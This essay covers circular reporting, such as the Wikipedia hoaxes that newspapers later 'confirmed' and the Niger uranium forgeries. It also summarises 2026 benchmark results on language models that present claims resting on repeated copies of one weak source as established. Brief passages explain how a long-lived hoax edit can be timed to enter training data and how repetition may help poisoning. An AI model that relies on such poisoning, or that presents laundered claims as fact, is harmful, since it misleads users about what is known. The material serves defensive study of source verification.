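When a claim is simply copied, a reader can trace it to its real origin. Someone who traces ten reprints of a story about a march eventually reaches the news agency's reporter and can ask how she counted the crowd. In a circular case, the footnote leads to a well-known newspaper, and the reader has good reason to stop there, even though the newspaper's article is itself a copy of a claim that may have started as a joke.

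### Two loops on Wikipedia

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up and gave no source. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) reports that Breves searched for the phrase about a year later and found it on hundreds of other websites. In June 2010 several British newspapers used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Wikipedia's article later cited a newspaper as its source for the name, and books from two university presses used the name too. Editors removed the name from the article in May 2014, after *The New Yorker* exposed the joke.

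Another loop took only a few days. On Sunday 8 February 2009, the day before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in his Wikipedia entry. On Monday the tabloid *Bild* printed the longer name on its front page. The news site Spiegel Online used it in an article about journalists asking the minister to recite his name. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, Spiegel Online later admitted that its writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA had sent the correct one.

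Wikipedia's editors removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. Someone supplied the Spiegel Online article (Slashdot, *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*), and the false name went back in (Techdirt, *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again*, 2009). The prankster confessed on a media-criticism site.

| Step | Coati | Guttenberg | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds the claim without a source | July 2008 | 8 February 2009 | Ask for a source before accepting the edit |
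| The press repeats it | June 2010 | 9 February 2009 | Look it up outside Wikipedia, in a zoology reference book or DPA's report |
| Wikipedia cites the press | By May 2014 | By 12 February 2009 | Compare the article's date with the edit history, and ask where the outlet got the claim |

An editor asked for a source in the Guttenberg case, but only after the press had created one. By then, only the check in the last row could have helped. Wikipedia makes that check fairly easy because it keeps every version of an article with the time of each edit. The coati's nickname first appeared online in July 2008, so a 2010 newspaper article could not have been its origin.

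An article published after the edit could have taken the claim from it, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. A journalist who phoned the minister's office on Monday would also have published after the edit, and that article would have been real evidence. Confirming a loop therefore requires finding out where the outlet got the claim.

The claim that people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark was false when Breves wrote it, but it arguably became true after hundreds of websites and several newspapers had used the name.

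### What "verifiable" means on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check each statement against a reliable source. Quotations, and anything that has been or is likely to be challenged, need a citation next to them, which the person who adds or restores the material must provide. A reliable source is, roughly, a published one with a reputation for checking facts. Wikipedia itself and most sites with user-written content don't qualify.

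The policy also forbids citing websites that copy Wikipedia or publications that rely on it for the statement in question. The citations in both loops broke this rule, but an editor reading the newspaper articles could hardly have known, because outlets often don't say when they take a fact from Wikipedia.

"Verifiable" therefore means that a suitable source supports the statement, not that the statement is true. Until 2012 the policy's opening stated that the threshold for including material was "verifiability, not truth". For example, in 2009 someone changed the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, to 1991 on Wikipedia, and a BBC article repeated the date in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the wrong date was hard to remove because the BBC normally counts as reliable. Editors restored the right date only after an American television station covered the mistake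 in 2019, which gave them a published source to cite.

A statement can also be true but unverifiable. A Slashdot commenter complained that a Wikipedia article misspelled his nickname, copying another website's mistake, and that he couldn't correct it because he had no published proof of the correct spelling.

The rule makes sense because Wikipedia has no staff to examine birth certificates or interview witnesses, and its volunteers can't tell whether an anonymous editor who claims to know the minister is lying. Relying on published sources leaves the checking to organisations that are supposed to do it, which works well as long as they check claims against something other than Wikipedia.

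### How long hoaxes survive

Editors undo most bad edits quickly, but some last for years. The Signpost (2020), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reported that an article on Mustelodon, an invented prehistoric mammal, had survived for 14 years and 9 months, longer than any other documented Wikipedia hoax at the time. The previous record was 14 years and 5 months, for an article on a nonexistent television show, which editors had also found in August 2020.

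Even then, when an editor marked the Mustelodon article for immediate deletion as a blatant hoax, someone objected, and the community discussed it before removing it. Editors who specialise in palaeontology also had to remove mentions of the animal from genuine articles.

BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes a hoax that lasted more than a decade. Wikipedia credited a fictional Scottish scientist with inventing the electric toaster, and the story fooled newspapers, teachers and officials. Some of the resulting press coverage was then cited as support for the claim. The hoax was exposed in 2022 after a 15-year-old pupil doubted the photograph at the top of the page.

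These cases are weak evidence of how long a typical hoax lasts, because people write about the extreme ones. They may also understate the maximum, since nobody can list a hoax that is still undiscovered. An edit that survives its first few days is probably much less likely to be caught after that, because the volunteers who watch recent changes have moved on to newer ones.

A long-lived hoax can also easily enter training data. An attacker whose edit will last only minutes has to make it just before a snapshot, but the coati's nickname would have been in every snapshot of the article for nearly six years.

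### One forgery, several routes

Reports can seem to confirm one another even if none of them cites another. In 2001 and 2002 Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy, tried to sell Western intelligence agencies forged documents in which Niger agreed to supply Iraq with uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* concluded that the seemingly independent reports that reached Washington were based on information in the forgeries.

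One route was a foreign intelligence service, which sent the CIA three reports between October 2001 and March 2002. The second included what the service called the verbatim text of the agreement. A week later the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report of a deal for 500 tons a year, without assessing whether the information was credible. In October 2002 Martino offered the documents to an Italian journalist, who took copies to the US embassy in Rome to ask whether they were authentic. The State Department passed them to the CIA and to nuclear experts at three other agencies.

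A US intelligence official told the newspaper that analysts had not realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors". The official called this "circular reporting", the usual term in intelligence work. By the definition used here, it was mostly a case of hidden shared origin, because the reports led back to the forgery rather than to one another, but the effect on a reader who counts reports is the same.

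Some analysts were also impressed that the agreement matched earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's 1999 trip to Niger. The match was weaker support than it seemed, because a forger who knew about the trip could have built the story around it.

Fairly simple checks exposed the documents. In March 2002 the CIA noticed that the agreement gave the wrong day of the week for a date, Wednesday instead of Friday. French technicians who examined the papers that year immediately judged them forgeries. The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* (2005) also reports that French intelligence repeatedly told the CIA there was no evidence for the allegation.

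A declassified paper on the US Department of Justice's website records that in early February 2003 US officials were still telling the International Atomic Energy Agency about two "streams of reporting" on Iraq and uranium. The agency received copies of documents on the subject that month. Jacques Baute, who led its work on Iraq, searched Google for a detail in a letter dated 2000 and attributed to Niger's president. The letter referred to the constitution of 1965, but Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. On 7 March the agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. US agencies had held copies since October 2002, and apparently none of them had checked the names and dates.

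The British government maintained that its own claim, that Iraq had *sought* uranium in Africa, rested on more than one source. Some evidence also came from outside the documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* cites the CIA's summary of a 2002 visit to Niger by Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador. According to that summary, a former prime minister said an Iraqi delegation had tried to start trade talks and that he believed it wanted uranium.

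His account had a separate origin and gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in uranium, but it gave none to the claim that Niger had agreed to sell 500 tons. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium after 1991.

### Pages that models write

Language models can lengthen these chains, because people publish what the models write and search tools then find it. Google's chatbot Bard used a joke on the forum Hacker News as its source for an answer that Google had shut it down. A news article reported on a tweet of that answer, and in March 2023 Microsoft's rival chatbot, Bing, cited the article when it gave users the same answer. A largely machine-written site also repeated the false story of Donald Trump's death from rabies before a search tool did.

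Loops that pass through a model's training data take longer and are harder to prove. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, and probably arose when software digitising a 1950s paper joined words from two neighbouring columns. It has since appeared in several research papers. In 2025, researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that GPT-3 and some later models completed scientific passages with the phrase, while older models did not. A scientist who accepts such a suggestion puts the phrase into another paper, which could plausibly enter the next training corpus, though the tests did not show this last step happening.

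Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose, such as the question-and-answer data that Olmo 3's developers derived from Wikipedia. If someone had produced data like this from the coati article in 2013, it might have included the nickname without the footnote or the edit history, which a reader would need to discover the loop.

Wikipedia's editors have tried to keep machine-written text out. In August 2025 the English edition began allowing administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it, such as references to works that don't exist. In March 2026 editors banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing of an editor's own text and for translation, as long as a person checks the result.

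The ban is hard to enforce against someone who edits the output carefully. It also covers Wikipedia's articles but not the sources they cite. If a newspaper published a model-written article based on a Wikipedia page, citing that article on Wikipedia would break only the older rule against circular sources, and editors would have the same trouble noticing.

### Testing research agents for laundering

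In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models detect that several pages depend on one weak source. In each of the 100 main scenarios, a model must answer a question about something invented, such as the founding year of a fictional town, and state how well established the answer is. It receives five web pages that give the same answer, all of which lead back to a single weak origin, for example an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Every page shows which of the others it cites.

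The researchers call it laundering when a model presents such a claim as established fact. To catch models that doubt everything, they added 96 matching scenarios in which at least two independent primary records support the claim. Seven of the 12 models they tested laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak claims.

Some models may have avoided laundering only because the origin's wording gave it away. The researchers therefore wrote another 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The scenarios in each pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages rest on one origin or two. The table gives results for nine of the models.

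| Claims called established (%) | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
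| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

Haiku and Sonnet laundered almost nothing in the main test but accepted most neutral claims that had a single origin, so in the main test they were apparently responding to the weak source's wording. Of the 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers much when the citations changed. Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the laundered answers explicitly mentioned agreement between sources.

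The weak source's caveat helps only if the model sees it. In a small trial with 30 scenarios, the researchers left out the original page and gave the models only the confident copies. GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 of the 30 claims, and Haiku laundered five. When every page kept the original caveat, neither model laundered any.

Warnings can also be lost when one model examines the pages and passes a summary to another that writes the answer, as happens in many research systems. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular. But when it had to answer from only its own written summary of the pages, it called 76 of them established. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced that number to three.

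The most effective remedy was to have a stronger model judge the sources once and pass on its verdict in a fixed form. With verdicts from Opus, four cheaper OpenAI models laundered none of 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. Having Opus explain the sourcing in ordinary prose also prevented laundering, but the cheaper models then accepted only 344 of the well-supported claims, because Opus sometimes added unnecessary doubts. Information about the citations was less useful than a verdict, and GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 of 30 claims when given a full list of which page cited which.

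The cheaper models followed the label they were given, so a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good. When a weaker model supplied the labels, it wrongly labeled some weak origins as independent evidence, and the cheaper models accepted 159 of the 164 mislabeled claims.

The rates depend on the test material. The five commercial models that laundered most averaged 67% on the main scenarios, which Claude Opus wrote. On smaller sets written by o3 and by a Gemini model, they averaged 31% and 39%, though they still did worst. The tests were also easier than the same task on the web, where pages often omit their sources. A real system would first have to work out who copied whom, using publication dates and copy detection.

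The researchers also tried 20 real incidents, including the coati and Guttenberg cases. For ten of the others, they used archived pages to confirm that the claim began as an unsourced Wikipedia edit. In six of those ten, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its claim, and one still did when they collected the data.

Given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini rated seven of these ten claims as established and Opus rated one, though Opus's answers sometimes drew on prior knowledge that a claim had been debunked. Adding a page that explained the error reduced GPT-4o-mini's total to one. Adding the original unsourced Wikipedia text left the total at seven, because the model counted the text as another agreeing source. In one of the ten cases, an editor had marked the original sentence as needing a citation, but the pages that copied the claim omitted the mark.

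## How language models respond to repeated claims

Every claim in LaunderBench came with five agreeing pages, so the test could not show how much the agreement itself affected models' answers. Measuring that effect requires changing the number of copies while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A copy adds no evidence, so three copies of a report should move a model's answer no further than one does. In most of the 2026 experiments that made this comparison, three copies moved the answer much further than one.

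### One account, quoted twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional subjects. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first with unlabelled tables and then with an invented source named above each one. The change in probability measures the model's preference between the sources. If an answer rises from 50% to 60% when its table is labelled with a government office and the other with a newspaper, the model favours the office by ten percentage points.

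Across 7,440 pairs, 11 of the 13 models favoured government offices and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The researchers then compared one table from a government office with social media accounts that agreed with each other.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference (points) | Source favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different account | 33.9 | Social media, in all 13 models |
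| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 | Government |
| Two tables, both from the same account | 30.0 | Social media, in all 13 models |

Favouring two accounts over one office can be reasonable. If the accounts are independent and each is right 65% of the time, their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than a claim from an office that is right 75% of the time. But the same number of accounts support the answer in the first two rows, so the evidence in both is the same. The models switched answers only when the table appeared twice, and it made little difference whether the second table came from a new account or the original one.

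The models usually favored the repeated table even when it had no source and the other table did. Telling them to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original preferences.

Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. They also added a prompt about credibility. When a table from a government office competed with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the office. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. But the test used the same tables and two-way choice, and the researchers do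 not know whether the method would work on ordinary documents.

None of the 13 models could reason step by step before answering, which may have made the effect larger. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Reprints about invented people

Metales and colleagues, who measured copying in the news, also tested whether models that judge claims treat reprints as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could have learned the answers in training. They gave each model one or more short reports from invented outlets and required it to answer "true" or "false". Without any report, no model answered "true" for more than 1% of the claims.

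| False claims accepted (%) | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and a note that they share one origin | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

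Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small enough to run on a single computer, accepted claims much more often after three copies of a report than after one. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate could hardly increase.

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi4, responded differently when all three copies of a claim came from one outlet. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so it was reacting to the number of outlets. Phi4 still accepted 62%, three times its rate for a single report, so repetition alone also affected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted more to wording and accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, although different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting.

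Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Phi4 still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so the longer prompt doesn't explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts were cut off before a verdict, but excluding those raises its acceptance rate for ten copies only to 61%.

The note about a shared origin had almost no effect on the small models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim, but also every true claim about invented people. Its acceptance rate should have fallen only to about 64%, the rate for a single report. The note seems to have worked as a general warning. The forced choice probably exaggerated this effect, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" to every claim with the note when allowed to.

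Repetition had less influence on claims about facts covered in the models' training. Phi4 accepted 7% of false claims about familiar facts when given no report and 24% when given three copies of one. Repetition is therefore most effective for claims about new or obscure subjects, and the same may be true of poisoned training data.

### Paraphrases against separate arguments

Real searches usually return pages with different wording, some of which contain separate arguments. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages.

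For 200 of the questions, Naphade recorded a model's initial answer and then showed the model up to ten documents arguing the opposite. These were separate web documents in one condition and machine-written paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Answers changed (%) | Separate documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| A Gemini 2.5 model | 63.7 | 75.6 |
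| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

With 200 questions, a gap of six or seven points in one model could be chance, but paraphrases came out ahead in all four.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest that the paraphrases did not change more answers because they were better written than the web pages. When the model saw only one or two documents, separate web pages changed more answers than paraphrases did, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. If better writing were the cause, paraphrases should have had the advantage from the first document.

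About three quarters of the web passages in GroupQA were automatically rated "weak", so ten separate documents did not necessarily make a strong case, and a careful reader might reasonably have kept the same answer after reading them. But ten versions of one document make no stronger case than the original.

When the models first saw one document on each side, repetition changed every model's answers less often, and Llama-3.1-70B gave separate documents relatively more weight than paraphrases. Some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain tests. Naphade suggests that retrieval systems should look for dissenting documents. This would help on disputed questions, but an invented claim on a new subject may have no dissenting documents.

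### Repeats that count for less

One large study, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), found the opposite pattern for exact repeats. It examined how open models combine a proposed answer with the answer they already favour. In one part, nine models worked on arithmetic problems while a calculator tool, a user or both proposed an answer. The researchers measured how much each message changed the odds of the proposed answer.

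If each of two independent messages alone would make a wrong answer ten times as likely relative to the correct one, together they should make it 100 times as likely. In the nine models, the second message's effect was 39% to 71% smaller than the first's on a logarithmic scale, so the two messages in this example would make the wrong answer only about 20 to 41 times as likely. When the calculator's message appeared twice word for word, the repeat had little effect.

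This conflicts with the results from the fictional tables, where an identical repeat was enough to change which source the models preferred. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The tasks may matter more, because a model can work out a sum but not the nationality of an invented woman. No experiment here has compared the two tasks using the same form of repetition.

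The models gave a user's message less weight when it followed a calculator's, even though the prompt gave no sign that one had copied the other. The smaller effect of a second message therefore does not mean that the models had identified which sources were independent. A discount of that size would be right for only some pairs of sources.

### Models from late 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are out of date. Llama 3.2 and phi4 came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Kawada and Kellis included some newer models, such as Gemma 4, but only open ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four commercial models from the second half of 2026 on problems with exact answers.

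In each of the 2,976 problems, the model has to give the probability that a hidden yes-or-no value is yes. Two sources each provide three reports, and every report is right 65% of the time. The three reports from one source may be independent, partly dependent or exact copies. The prompt states which reports share a source and gives the numbers that describe their dependence, so Bayes' rule gives the correct probability.

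For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave them.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct worth of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 |

Clemen and Winkler's formula for numerical estimates would give slightly higher values for the middle rows, 1.9 and 1.4.

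Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies almost the weight of three independent reports. With even starting odds and no other evidence, those copies would raise its probability estimate to about 86%, when the correct figure is 65%. Two larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, made almost no errors. All but two of Opus's answers and all but one of Sol's were within 0.001 of the correct probability. The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, made the opposite mistake, often repeating the starting probability as if there were no reports.

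Opus and Sol could reason before answering, but the researchers had switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so the gap may come partly from the settings. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. When the researchers later instructed it not to, its exactly correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs took place at different times, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

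The two older open models in the study did even worse with exact copies. Qwen2.5-32B weighted three copies as heavily as 3.4 reports, and Gemma-3-27B weighted them as heavily as 5.5.

The best current models can therefore discount copies correctly when told how the reports are related, but the test does not show that they can work this out themselves. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the strength of the dependence in words instead of giving exact numbers. Opus then gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, fairly close to the correct figure of 1.70. But the prompt still stated which reports shared a source, which web pages often do not.

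### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A model may recognize, when asked, that several claims share an origin and still ignore this when weighing evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several papers.

One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The model starts with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. One later paper analyzes the same patients, and another reports on a different trial, ARISE, so only the ARISE paper provides independent evidence. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 which later paper was independent. In separate conversations, they gave it one later paper at a time and asked it to assess the combined evidence.

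In all three cases of this kind, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial ten times out of ten. But when it assessed the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent support in all 15 attempts. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats, so it seems to have treated a new title and new analyses as a new study.

The test covered only three cases, with five attempts at each, so the result gives little idea of how often the mistake occurs across medicine. The second paper may contain useful new findings, but it doesn't show that the drug works in a different group of patients, as a second trial could. In two later cases, telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial removed the error, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. The same instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B.

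Other experiments have similarly found that models can use information they reject when asked to judge it. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when asked to check them, but gave every one as its answer when asked to solve the puzzles with those solutions in the prompt.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found that language models could say which websites were more trustworthy but still used information from untrustworthy sources. When the only relevant document was fiction or an unsigned rant, every model used its information more than 35% of the time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when it did not know. The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and the test did not involve repetition. The results still suggest that removing copies of a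 claim won't be enough for a model that accepts a single bad source, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with 93% of the false claims about invented people.

Adding more models does not necessarily help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared one feed of information. Their acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both when the group decided by majority vote and when another model reviewed their conclusions. The reviewing model could read the original material, so a lack of information does not fully explain the failure.

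### How people respond

People also give repeated claims more weight than they should. In one experiment, people watched a video of a crime and then read three eyewitness reports containing misleading details. Some details appeared in one report and others in all three, and the reports came from either one witness or three. Repeated details misled people more, but the number of witnesses made no difference. People who had not seen the video were also more confident about the repeated details, regardless of how many witnesses gave them.

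The usual explanation is that a repeated claim feels familiar, and people mistake the familiarity for a sign of truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In 2019, Yousif, Aboody and Keil described a related mistake, the "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish true agreement among sources from false agreement.

Later work suggests that the illusion has limits. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two experiments on an imitation social media site, where people rated their confidence in a claim as supporting posts accumulated. After a few posts, people gave about the same weight to repeated posts from one source as to posts from several independent sources. As the number of posts grew, the independent sources influenced people more than the single source did.

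Llama-3.1-70B showed roughly the reverse in Naphade's test, where separate documents were more persuasive at first and paraphrases were more persuasive later. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since people rated posts about a claim and the model read long passages arguing against its own answer. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model will start to discount repetition at the same point as a person.

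Models also differ in how repetition affects their ratings. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models a simulated news feed and asked them to rate some claims they had already seen. Like people, Gemma-3-4B rated repeated claims as more truthful without a similar rise in its other ratings. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims higher on every quality, including truth. GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated claims as more truthful and was slightly more sceptical of them. Llama-3.1-8B rated them as slightly more truthful but lower on other qualities. Simulations that use such models in place of people could therefore reach different conclusions about how false claims spread, depending on the model used.

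### Repetition in a prompt and in training

In all the model tests above, the copies appeared in the prompt, so the model did not change. The results therefore apply more to search tools and research agents than to poisoned training data.

A model has less opportunity to detect copying during training than in a prompt. Three copies in a prompt sit close together, so the model can compare their wording or use a note about their origin. In a training corpus, the same copies may be billions of words apart, and ordinary pretraining includes no signal that the model has already learned from the same report. A model that discounts copies perfectly in a prompt could still learn a false claim from repeated training text.

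Earlier poisoning experiments showed that a larger share of false statements in training data can change more of a model's answers, but they did not compare copies with independent reports. Metales and colleagues came closer to this comparison with a small model that kept learning from a simulated stream of news. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The model learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained only on the first report of each claim. This difference could be due to chance.

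That result does not mean repetition is harmless in training. The program regularly trained the model again on claims it had already accepted, so even a claim from a single report appeared in training more than once. In pretraining, far more other text also affects what the model learns than in this simulation.

Repetition had a clearer effect when another model decided which claims to accept for training. When phi4 was the judge and saw every copy, the learning model absorbed 83% of the false claims about invented people. When phi4 saw only one report from each group of detected copies, the figure fell to 51%. The same change made almost no difference when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, because it usually accepted a claim after seeing a single report.

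Removing copies reduced the share of copied false claims that the four judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, but reduced the share of true claims they accepted by no more than about four. However, the detector in this version of the test compared wording, so it gave no protection when the copies were paraphrases.

To measure how much independence matters during training, researchers could train one model on ten copies of a report and another on ten independent reports of the same event, with equal amounts of text. They could then compare how strongly each model favours the claim, which would separate the effect of independent reporting from that of repetition.

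## What should count as verified

A model that ignored copies would still need a standard for deciding which claims to accept, and so do the people who build its training data. Counting reports is the simplest standard, but it fails when most of the reports are copies. The alternative is to consider where the reports came from. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Agreement between sources supports a claim only to the extent that the sources would have been likely to disagree if it were false.
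2. On the open web, extra reports cost almost nothing to produce.
3. Verification should therefore weigh how many separate origins a claim has, how reliable they are and what they checked.
4. People and software can trace origins well enough to do this.

If all four premises hold, a claim on a thousand pages may be unverified while a claim on two pages is well supported. The premise about agreement follows from probability theory and is the hardest to dispute. The premise about tracing origins depends on how well current methods work and has the weakest support.

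### Repeating a claim and checking it

*Against bot democracy* (Tanasoca, 2019) compares counting a repeated claim twice to counting one person's vote twice. In its main example, twenty scientists run the same experiment and report to a team leader. A trainee, Jim, doesn't watch the experiment and copies the report of his mentor, Kate. Jim's report should get no weight because the team leader has already counted Kate's.

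If Jim and Kate had watched the same test tube and written separate reports, Tanasoca would give both some weight, but less than reports from colleagues who watched other test tubes. Even those colleagues might all have used the same contaminated batch of chemicals. Independence therefore comes in degrees. Tanasoca is mainly concerned with complete repetition, which people can avoid.

A repeated claim can still add evidence, because the person repeating it may have checked it first. If Jim had looked for mistakes in Kate's notes, his agreement would have been some evidence, like that of the follower who catches half of a source's errors. Tanasoca accepts that a person who repeats a claim because it fits their own knowledge adds some information, though less than a new observation would.

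This objection doesn't undermine the premise, because someone who repeats a claim carefully could have disagreed with it. In practice, though, a web page rarely shows whether its author checked anything. Tanasoca doubts that most reposts on social media reflect much thought, because the platforms reward quick reactions. A reasonable default is to give a repeat no extra weight unless its author states what they checked, for example by naming a document they consulted. This default will underrate some careful editors, but they can fix that by describing their checks.

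Tanasoca also proposes that people say where they got a claim and where that source got it. She asks for only these two steps because tracing every claim to its origin would make conversation impossible, but she would set stricter duties for politicians and others with large audiences. She expects people to cooperate because listeners prefer information they can recognise as new. That seems optimistic for the web, where a site that doesn't credit a news agency may appear to have done the reporting itself.

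### Repetition without an attacker

People were producing duplicate reports before language models made it easy. Tanasoca describes how some governments tried to influence United Nations reviews of their human rights records by funding many supposedly independent organisations. These organisations submitted numerous reports, many of them identical, which could have drowned out those from organisations that really were independent.

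But most repeated claims don't come from attackers. Metales and colleagues found that news articles matched mainly because of agency stories, shared ownership and licensed content, which are all ordinary business. Many of the claims in those articles are presumably true, so treating popularity as a sign of manipulation would mean discarding a lot of good information.

Copies of a claim should be discounted even when there is no attacker. A reprint adds no evidence even if it is made honestly, and newspapers can spread a news agency's honest mistake as widely as a lie. After the copies are discounted, the claim still has the support of the original report.

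The objection does show that copying is not evidence against a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to treat it as such after reading that reports shared an origin.

### Lone witnesses and established institutions

Newsrooms have long tried to count independent sources instead of publications. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures* sets a basic rule of two independent sources for a story, typically the main news agencies or a freelance reporter who regularly works for the BBC. In the Reuters Institute's *How the BBC fact-checks celebrity deaths*, a BBC journalist explains that an Instagram post alone would not be enough to report someone's death.

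A strict version of this rule would shut out a lone truthful witness, such as the only whistleblower willing to describe a fraud or the only reporter in a small town. Newsrooms therefore make exceptions. The Associated Press (AP) tells reporters to hold a story while they look for more sources, but in rare cases it accepts one authoritative person whose information is detailed enough to leave no doubt. For breaking news, the BBC allows a single source if the story clearly names the source and states that there is no confirmation. The BBC does not consider the word "reportedly" enough.

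The BBC's approach answers the objection better than AP's because it separates publishing a claim from treating it as confirmed, so readers can still hear from a lone witness. A dataset builder can do the same by keeping the witness's account and labelling it as having one origin. Detail is a less reliable test now that language models can easily invent names and figures.

Another objection to AP's requirement that the person be authoritative is that ranking sources entrenches established institutions. The BBC generally accepts a single source if it is one of its own correspondents or an AP report of a White House statement. An equally accurate but unknown reporter would need a second source, and so would have fewer chances to build a reputation. Official sources can also get too much credit. An AP report is good evidence of what the White House said, but it doesn't show that the statement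 is true.

An editor has good reason to trust a familiar correspondent, because the editor knows their past work and can phone them with questions. But editors may start to trust sources for their status instead of their record of accuracy. Grading sources on the accuracy of their checked statements in each subject would reduce this risk, especially if some of the checks went to new and little-known sources. It wouldn't remove the risk, because a small site may publish too few checkable statements to earn a reliable grade.

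Counting reports also entrenches institutions, and probably more so. A company that owns forty newspapers can print one article in all of them. Counting origins would let two independent local witnesses outweigh all forty copies if each witness were as reliable as the article's author.

### Counting rules in a simulated news stream

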